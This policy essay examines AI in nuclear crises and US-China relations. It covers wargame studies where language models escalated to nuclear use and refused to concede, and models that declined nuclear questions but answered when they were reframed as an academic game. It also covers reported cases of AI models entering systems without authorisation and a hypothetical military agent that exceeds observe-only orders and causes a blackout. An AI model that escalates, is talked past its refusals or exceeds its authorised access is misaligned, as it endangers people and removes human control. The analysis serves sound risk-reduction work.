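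GPT-5.2 won none of its games against other models when there was no deadline and 75 per cent of them when there was one, because it became much more willing to use nuclear weapons as defeat approached. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, an incoming missile imposes a deadline, and someone who had tested the model only without deadlines would have thought it very cautious.

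The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, by Jensen and colleagues, tests AI models on single decisions rather than on a crisis that unfolds. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising, and in some escalation prompts they added that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. Eight American and Chinese models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, for about 380,000 answers.

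In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Baidu's ERNIE recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often, in 8 per cent of its answers, and GLM, another Chinese model, did so most often, in 23 per cent. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in 2 per cent or more of its answers. The country affected these rates more than the added sentences did. On average, models recommended a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. The added sentences raised no model's rate by more than about 8 percentage points.

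The difference between nuclear use in 95 per cent of games and in under 2 per cent of answers is smaller than it looks. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use at least once. The rest of the difference probably comes from the design of the two tests.

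### What the simulations say about real crises

Payne's prompts encouraged boldness by giving one country a leader with a high tolerance for risk and, in some scenarios, stating that an opportunity might not come again. The language of a prompt can also matter. In Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), models advised a fictional nuclear power in a dispute with a country that had no nuclear weapons. When only the language changed, some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Several models also refused to answer a direct question about using nuclear weapons but answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues used only English, so their results may not predict the answers a Chinese officer would get by asking in Chinese.

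Payne's scoring may partly explain why the models refused to concede. Every game had a winner, and conceding usually brought a model closer to losing. In a real crisis, a concession can leave both governments better off. The Cuban missile crisis ended partly because President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Payne also offers other explanations, including that the models' training may have made conceding harder to learn than escalating.

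Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev, and that models, which have nothing to lose, may not share it. But the people in Schneider and colleagues' wargame were in no danger either, and most of their teams did not use nuclear weapons. The two games were too different to compare directly, and Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with their models' answers.

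One model's results are a poor guide to another's. GLM, DeepSeek and ERNIE are all Chinese, but GLM and DeepSeek recommended nuclear options most often and ERNIE least often. Gemini gave the most consistent answers to the escalation questions and was also the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons, so consistent answers are not necessarily cautious ones. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

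The biggest difference between these tests and reality is that officials would use a model as an adviser. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A president can ignore a reckless recommendation, and an aide may never pass it on. But inconsistent advice can still do harm. In 24 per cent of the escalation prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. Two aides who each ask once have a 32 per cent chance of getting conflicting advice. An aide who already favours the threat and asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one answer that supports it, and could leave the others out when briefing the president.

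### AI in American and Chinese warning and command

Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed in 2024 that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), governments find it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches missiles on its own. But AI is entering nuclear operations through less dramatic work, such as sorting data.

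American early-warning systems already detect and track missiles semi-automatically, and people interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two projects that would extend this automation. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for a system that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

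Admiral Correll said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the mission of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, because it helps interpret large streams of data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes this and an October 2024 remark by his predecessor that AI could allow "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". Commanders might welcome such integration, but it would also increase entanglement.

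Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, describe a more modest role for AI. They think the Pentagon's nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" to intelligence analysis, planning and office work, though the Pentagon is adding AI to the cyber defences of its nuclear command systems. The two accounts are compatible if Strategic Command uses AI mainly to read data rather than to plan nuclear operations.

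Much less is publicly known about what China has installed. Yuan finds Chinese interest in using AI for early warning, command and decision-making in both conventional and nuclear forces, and reports that the army is putting more effort into decision-support systems. Chinese writers hope these systems will speed up the cycle of observing, judging, deciding and acting. They also worry that AI will leave leaders less time to decide, that poor data will produce wrong assessments and that hackers could manipulate the systems. Some add that neither country will be able to predict what the other's AI will recommend, because nobody can see how it reaches its conclusions. American specialists have much the same fears.

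### How AI could slow a crisis down

AI could also make it easier for leaders to wait. Agahi suggests comparing the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, and checking sensors for unusual readings that point to a fault. Equipment failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American displays show incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing. Officers checked the warning sensors directly and found that they had detected nothing. Software that watched for such mismatches might have found the fault sooner. In the hijacked server example, similar software could recognise the criminals' tools and alert officials in both capitals that a third party was probably involved.

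AI is less useful for judging what a real launch means. In 1995, a real rocket alarmed Russian radar operators, but it was a Norwegian research rocket. Agahi points out that telling a threat from a harmless launch takes political and military context, which an AI system may lack.

A good adviser might also suggest options that tired officials have missed. Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, and models chose it in 12 of 64 answers in the escalation scenarios. Across all four subjects, the alternatives that models proposed tended to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Only one included a nuclear element. Fixed lists of options may therefore make models look less inventive than they are.

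In one of Payne's games, Claude's reasoning correctly described how each country might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for a coming first strike, and it de-escalated. In another, its reasoning described a similar spiral, but it escalated sharply on the grounds that backing down would look weak. An official could get some benefit from the analysis in both games while ignoring the recommendation to escalate.

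Faster analysis gives leaders more time to think only if military plans don't use up the time saved. If AI cuts the time needed to assess an alarm from ten minutes to two, a president gains eight minutes to call Beijing or look for a fault. But military planners could instead use those eight minutes to plan for faster retaliation, and each side would have some reason to do so if it expected the other to do the same.

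### What a human in the loop can do

Keeping "a human in the loop" means that a person must approve certain actions before a machine can take them. This prevents a program from launching missiles by itself, but it doesn't ensure that the person will notice when the program is wrong. The person may trust the machine's information and analysis over their own judgment, a tendency called automation bias. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) notes that leaders under stress are vulnerable to this bias, and that the output of AI systems often sounds confident when it is wrong.

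Suppose an AI warning system reports an attack, and the evidence so far makes it 50 per cent likely that the attack is real. The president asks a duty officer to confirm it. An officer who can check a separate radar might confirm 95 per cent of real attacks and only 10 per cent of false alarms, so a confirmation would raise the probability to about 90 per cent. But an officer who has three minutes and sees only the AI system's own display might confirm 90 per cent of false alarms as well as 95 per cent of real attacks. A confirmation would then raise the probability to only about 51 per cent.

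In both cases the president hears that the system and an officer agree. A president who assumes that the officer checked independently will put the probability at 90 per cent when it should be 51. With the first-strike threshold of 60 per cent used earlier, that mistake makes launching look better than waiting.

Agahi gives an example from conventional war of what can happen when nobody adequately verifies the intelligence. On 28 February 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The US military was using AI in that war to analyse intelligence and identify targets, which made targeting much faster. That alone does not establish that AI chose the school, but faster targeting leaves people less time to catch a mistake, whether a person or an AI made it.

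The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* concludes that it is unclear what meaningful human control would mean if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if events move so fast that they need AI to keep up. The example of the duty officer suggests that the person needs at least a source of information that does not pass through the same software, enough time to consult it, and the authority to say no. A Chinese leader with six minutes to respond to a missile from a nearby submarine would have the authority but probably not enough time to consult a second source.

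The person also needs a reasonable set of choices. The Arms Control Association worries that commanders under pressure will receive algorithm-generated menus of options. If the model behaved like those in Payne's games, the menu might contain five ways to escalate and no concession. The president could choose any of them, but the software would have excluded the kind of bargain that Kennedy made.

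In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), Shanahan distinguishes the authority to command nuclear forces from the hardware and software through which leaders exercise it. A promise of human control covers the authority, but Shanahan thinks the greater danger may lie in AI that speeds up decisions and changes what commanders believe, often in conventional systems that nobody classifies as nuclear. Perry World House is less worried about the pace of adoption, because militaries take years to work a new technology into their training and routines. This gives both countries some time to test their systems, though a tool that officers can use by typing a question may spread faster than a new missile.

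Some leaders may not want full control over a nuclear response. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An adversary can more easily doubt a threat to retaliate when a person could lose their nerve, so automating the response can make the threat more believable. But a government that did this would lose its chance to stop after a false alarm, and its adversary would have to trust software it could not inspect.

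## Hotlines, warnings and agreed limits

If a government's AI agent mistakenly cuts power to part of another country, that government will want to explain the mistake quickly. But a government that ordered the blackout might send the same message, so the message alone would do little to reassure the other country.

### What makes a message believable

A message changes the receiver's mind only if guilty and innocent governments are not equally likely to send it. Bayes's rule, in its odds form, gives

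odds of guilt after = odds before × (chance that a guilty government sends it / chance that an innocent one does)

If guilty and innocent governments would both deny everything, a denial does not change the odds of guilt. If a guilty government would send a certain message one time in ten and an innocent one eight times in ten, the ratio of those probabilities is 1/8, and the message lowers even odds of guilt to 1 to 8, or a probability of about 11 per cent. A message can have such a low ratio if it is hard to fake, damaging to the sender if false, or easy to check.

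The receiver of a crisis message first has to know who sent it. AI can imitate a president's voice, and a third party that staged an attack to look like another country's could also fake an apology from that country. A dedicated encrypted line removes most of this problem. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which a letter from Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to reach Kennedy. The line carried printed text rather than speech, which reduced the risk of mistranslation.

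A message is more credible when the sender would lose something by lying. A president who breaks a promise will have more trouble being believed next time, but a government planning a nuclear attack may not care about that. Giving up hidden access to the other side's networks is a better signal because the sender can't undo the move.

Some hotline messages need little trust because the recipient can check them. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, and the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Soviet ships were in the Mediterranean, so Moscow had some means of checking where the aircraft went.

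### From Lima to Shenzhen

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Erica Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, cites this as a forerunner of the 2026 agreements. China had not been keen. Four months before Lima, The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use* (2024) explained that the United States had already made this promise in 2022, both alone and with Britain and France. It could therefore look as if Washington was coaxing China into a commitment that required nothing new of the United States.

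The 2024 statement includes no procedure for checking compliance. A year later, an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) was still urging the two presidents to have their governments work out how to implement and verify it. Both governments will probably keep the promise anyway, since neither has shown any wish to let a program launch its missiles.

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. Beijing had accepted by the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that week. The table compares the American text, as Lonergan quotes it, with the Chinese text in Xinhua's *China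 and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration prefers to call AI "super intelligence." *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. The wording could matter after an accident, because a cheap hacking tool that shut down a waterworks would not be a "super intelligence" incident in the usual sense of the term.

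The Chinese text also describes the two countries as building a relationship of "strategic stability". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the AI dialogue integral to that vision, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The term has its broad Chinese sense here and commits neither side to anything about nuclear weapons. The last item on the list is more practical: the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details.

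Bessent described a fuller agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expects the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary listed neither subject.

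The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it.

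The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both sides had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which concerns only nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The limit to "major" operations could also leave a gap, because a campaign of 200 six-hour blackouts might not include any single operation that counts as major.

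The dialogue due in November may not have taken place. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November, and no public report of a separate session seems to have appeared by early December. Officials may have met quietly, or the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen may have taken the dialogue's place. The presidents are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Who would answer

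Neither government has said publicly who staffs the incident channel, which incidents belong on it, or what the receiver should do after an alert. In one example from EconoTimes, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the website had been Chinese, an American official would have had no agreed rule for deciding whether to report the incident.

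A reporting rule based on which network an AI system entered would be easier to apply than one based on how advanced the model was. It might cover any AI system that enters a nuclear, military or power network without authorization. But a government can only report intrusions it knows about. OpenAI took about a week to learn that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and the US government would presumably have learned of it even later.

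The channel may also connect the wrong people. The Treasury has led the US side, and the first AI dialogue took place inside the trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The foreign ministry's arms control department handles military AI in Beijing, while several agencies share responsibility for it in Washington. A trade official who received an alert would have to find the people monitoring the radars.

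A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. In early February 2023 a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across the United States, and an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but Beijing declined the call. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, uses this episode to question the value of the existing military hotline. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), she explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer", and that junior officers have no power to take the initiative.

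Beijing has been slow to respond to Washington in past crises. When an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Clinton for a week. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats waited hours for Chinese officials to return their calls. Beijing has also closed channels to show displeasure. It cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Beijing is therefore most likely to leave a hotline unanswered during a crisis over Taiwan, when the line would matter most.

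The balloon incident is a slightly unfair test, though, because Austin wanted to talk to somebody who could explain what had happened. A government reporting its own accident only needs the other side to read the message, and a text system can acknowledge receipt without an officer having to say anything.

The harder case is an accident by a Chinese AI agent, because someone in Beijing would have to approve an admission. Leaders could make this easier by approving a few short messages in peacetime, such as "we are aware of the incident and are investigating". Such a message wouldn't prove anything, but it would at least stop Washington from mistaking bureaucratic delay for guilt.

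### Confidence-building measures and the Cold War

Lonergan treats the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make one side's conduct easier for the other to read. They succeed if they prevent a misunderstanding, even if the AI race goes on as fast as before. She argues that people should not judge them as arms control, since they don't restrain either country's AI or change the balance between the two countries, and they have no verification or enforcement.

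She thinks both governments have a reason to want this much. They are competing hard in military AI, but both also worry about where it might lead. In a 2021 position paper on the subject, China warned of "the deepening of strategic miscalculation". China's worries differ somewhat from American ones, since it also sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule.

The Cold War record supports modest hopes for such measures, which helped most with accidents and much less with deliberate acts. In the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the American and Soviet navies promised to stop dangerous manoeuvres, including mock attacks on each other's ships, and to meet every year to review complaints. They kept meeting after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and by most accounts dangerous encounters became rarer. But the hotline between Washington and Moscow did not stop the United States from raising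 its nuclear alert level in October 1973, when it feared that Soviet troops would enter the Middle East war.

An AI agent exceeding its orders is this kind of accident. After a near collision at sea, however, both captains have seen the other ship, while the victim of an AI agent sees only what the agent did to the victim's own network. The agent's instructions, which would show whether anyone ordered the damage, are on the other side's computers. To settle a complaint, hacking units would have to show each other secret information, whereas naval officers could compare photographs.

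China has also long had doubts about such measures. Chinese analysts have sometimes compared them to a seat belt for a driver who intends to speed, meaning that the measures would let American ships and aircraft operate close to China at less risk. The objection has some force, because a reliable way to apologise for AI accidents might make both militaries a little more willing to send AI agents into places where accidents happen.

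Treaties look even less promising at present. Perry World House notes that the 2026 conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, but it thinks concern about AI could produce agreements where ordinary nuclear diplomacy has stalled. It also sees some advantage in private companies building most AI. Their testing standards are partly public, so two governments could refer to them in an agreement without opening up a secret programme.

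### Seven possible limits

In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit, Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, in which Melanie Sisson of Brookings set out an American view of acceptable military uses of AI and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai set out a Chinese one. Both had taken part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Neither government has publicly endorsed their proposals.

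According to AsiaOne, Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang proposes that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and that energy, finance and healthcare should have special protection. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The table also lists two older ideas: notice of missile launches and a promise to stay out of each other's nuclear networks.

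| Limit or measure | Could the other side detect a breach? | Would a spy agency want to breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI never decides to use nuclear weapons | Hardly ever | No |
| No autonomous attack on nuclear command systems | It might detect the attack, but not whether a person ordered it | Not much, since spies want to stay hidden |
| A person approves any serious cyberattack | No | Not much |
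| No attacks on power, banks or hospitals | Yes, after the damage | Only if the rule also bans entry |
| Military AI hotline | Yes, if nobody answers | No, though it might resist admitting an operation |
| Notice of missile launches | Yes, within minutes | No |
| No entry into nuclear networks | Only by finding the intruder | Yes, very much |

Requiring human approval of cyberattacks is a good rule, but outsiders cannot verify compliance because approval leaves no trace in the victim's network. The rule could also backfire. Once Beijing has promised that a person approves every serious attack, Washington has more reason to think that a blackout in Honolulu was deliberate. The promise therefore works better together with Jiang's hotline, which a government could use to say that an attack happened without the required approval.

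Jiang also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries don't use the same phrase for different amounts of machine autonomy. Agreeing on a definition may take some time. The experts in the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue wrote two parallel glossaries instead of one. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, they did this so that each side could understand precisely what the other meant.

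China and the United States have already accepted a version of the infrastructure rule. In 2015 a United Nations group that included both recommended that no state should intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure by cyber means, contrary to its obligations under international law. Volt Typhoon later gained access to American utilities. Beijing denies the intrusions, but it could also argue that they would not have broken the rule, because Volt Typhoon has not been caught damaging anything. Banning entry as well would close this gap, but both countries' intelligence services would resist it. In a war over Taiwan, the power grid would also supply ports and air bases, so the rule would probably protect civilians best before fighting began.

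Launch notification is the easiest measure on the list. A 1988 agreement commits the United States and Russia, as the Soviet Union's successor, to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. China signed a notification agreement with Russia in 2009 but has none with the United States, though Beijing gave Washington some notice before it fired a missile into the Pacific in September 2024. China fired another in July 2026, which Perry World House describes as the country's third test there and a reminder of how uncertain Beijing's motives remain.

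Advance notice of a missile test gives away very little, because satellites would see the launch anyway. It requires no reply, and it would help an AI warning system identify the launch as a test. But the notice has to reach the people on duty, and Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch never did. Notice also would not help with an unannounced launch in wartime.

### A pledge to leave nuclear networks alone

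A promise to stay out of nuclear networks would address the most dangerous intrusions, but it is probably the hardest to keep. An intelligence agency with a source inside a Chinese command network would argue, perhaps correctly, that the source keeps the peace by showing which alerts are defensive.

Suppose a government values access to such a network at 30 and would lose 100 if caught breaking a pledge to stay out. With a 20 per cent chance of discovery, its expected loss is 20, so it breaks the pledge. If AI defences raise that chance to 50 per cent, the expected loss rises to 50 and it stays out. Better detection would give governments more reason to keep the pledge, provided the victim could also tell who was behind the intrusion.

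If the pledge worked, defenders would benefit from fewer alarms, but each intrusion they found would be more frightening. If they would otherwise find ten intrusions over some years, nine by spies and one by hackers preparing an attack, each intrusion has a 10 per cent chance of being preparation for an attack. If the pledge stops six of the nine by spies but not the one by the hackers, four remain and the chance rises to 25 per cent.

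It is also unclear which networks a pledge against hacking nuclear systems should cover. India and Pakistan, which have agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. A similar list of nuclear networks would help hackers find targets. Without one, a hacker could break the pledge unknowingly, because some networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

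A narrower promise not to disrupt nuclear networks or send AI agents into them would restrict intelligence agencies less. Xi and President Obama set a partial precedent in September 2015, when they promised that their governments would not steal business secrets to benefit their own companies. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. American security firms saw fewer Chinese break-ins over the following year, but the decline had begun before the agreement, and in 2018 a senior NSA official said that China was violating it.

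### Safety talks and chip controls

China argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, according to AsiaOne. US conduct helps explain the concern. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, extending them to foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. On the day Bessent announced the understanding about military AI, he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

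A Chinese official deciding whether to report an escaped model through the incident channel can expect somebody in Washington to cite the report as a reason for more chip controls. Keeping chips out of the talks, as Bessent did in September, stops the chip dispute from blocking the talks, but it doesn't stop Washington from using what it learns there. American pilots who report their own mistakes to a NASA programme get some protection from penalties, on the theory that regulators would otherwise hear about fewer mistakes. Washington could similarly promise not to use incident reports in export decisions, though a future administration might ignore the promise.

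American officials, for their part, suspect that safety rules would slow the country in the lead. The Straits Times reports that in September Trump agreed to the alert system but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Beijing wants the main forum for governing AI to be the United Nations, where Washington would have less control. Academics on both sides suggest starting with more routine work. In Xiao's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a Tsinghua scholar supports Sisson's idea of first drawing up a hierarchy of risks. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests limited exchanges of technical information that isn't sensitive, EconoTimes reports. Both exercises could go ahead without settling the argument about chips.

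### A message after a blackout

Suppose an American military AI agent is mapping the network of a power company in Fujian, the Chinese province that faces Taiwan, during a crisis over the island. The agent has orders only to observe, but it opens a set of circuit breakers and blacks out the city of Xiamen. Its operators notice after 20 minutes and shut it down, and the White House has a message ready within an hour of the blackout.

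The message should come over the agreed line, with a second copy through the embassy, so that Beijing can rule out a forgery. It should also contain:

- the time the agent entered, the machines it worked from and the breakers it opened, which Chinese engineers can compare with their own records
- at least one thing they have not found yet, such as a second way in, because a third party could have copied anything that was already visible
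- the stolen passwords and the software flaw the agent used, so that the company can lock it out
- what Washington has done to stop the agent, and what it is still unsure of
- a time for the next message.

The passwords are the most persuasive item to hand over, because a government planning to black out Fujian again would want to keep them. American intelligence officers would hate to give them up, especially in a crisis, when the access is most valuable. The president would probably need to have agreed in principle beforehand to hand them over.

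The United States protects its credibility by saying what it is unsure of. If it tells Beijing that an AI agent has stopped, and a copy of the agent then cuts the power to Fuzhou, Beijing will treat the message as a trick.

The message is also easier to believe if it does not ask Beijing to keep its missile launchers in their garages, or anything similar, since a deceiver would want them kept there. Washington can add some reassurance by keeping its own bombers on the ground, where Chinese satellites can see them.

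An invented example shows how much a message's content could matter. Before any message arrives, Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that American leaders ordered the blackout. Its estimate of the chance of an American first strike, p, is 0.7 if they did and 0.1 if they did not, as in the earlier blackout example. The second and third columns show how often Beijing would expect each response from an innocent and a guilty Washington, respectively.

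| Washington's response within the hour | If innocent | If guilty | Chance that it ordered the attack | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 10% | 40% | 80% | 0.58 |
| A bare denial | 30% | 45% | 60% | 0.46 |
| Details that Beijing can check | 30% | 12% | 29% | 0.27 |
| Those details and the hidden access | 30% | 3% | 9% | 0.15 |

The bare denial raises p slightly from 0.40, because Beijing expected an innocent government to offer more. Silence raises p almost to the first-strike threshold of 0.6 used earlier. None of this would make Beijing forgive the intrusion, and it might still retaliate against the American hackers, but it would have much less reason to fear for its missiles.

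If the agent were Chinese and the blackout were in the United States, Beijing might need a day or more to approve its message. During that delay, Washington would be in the situation described in the top row of the table, unless its officials knew that Beijing would take just as long if it were innocent.
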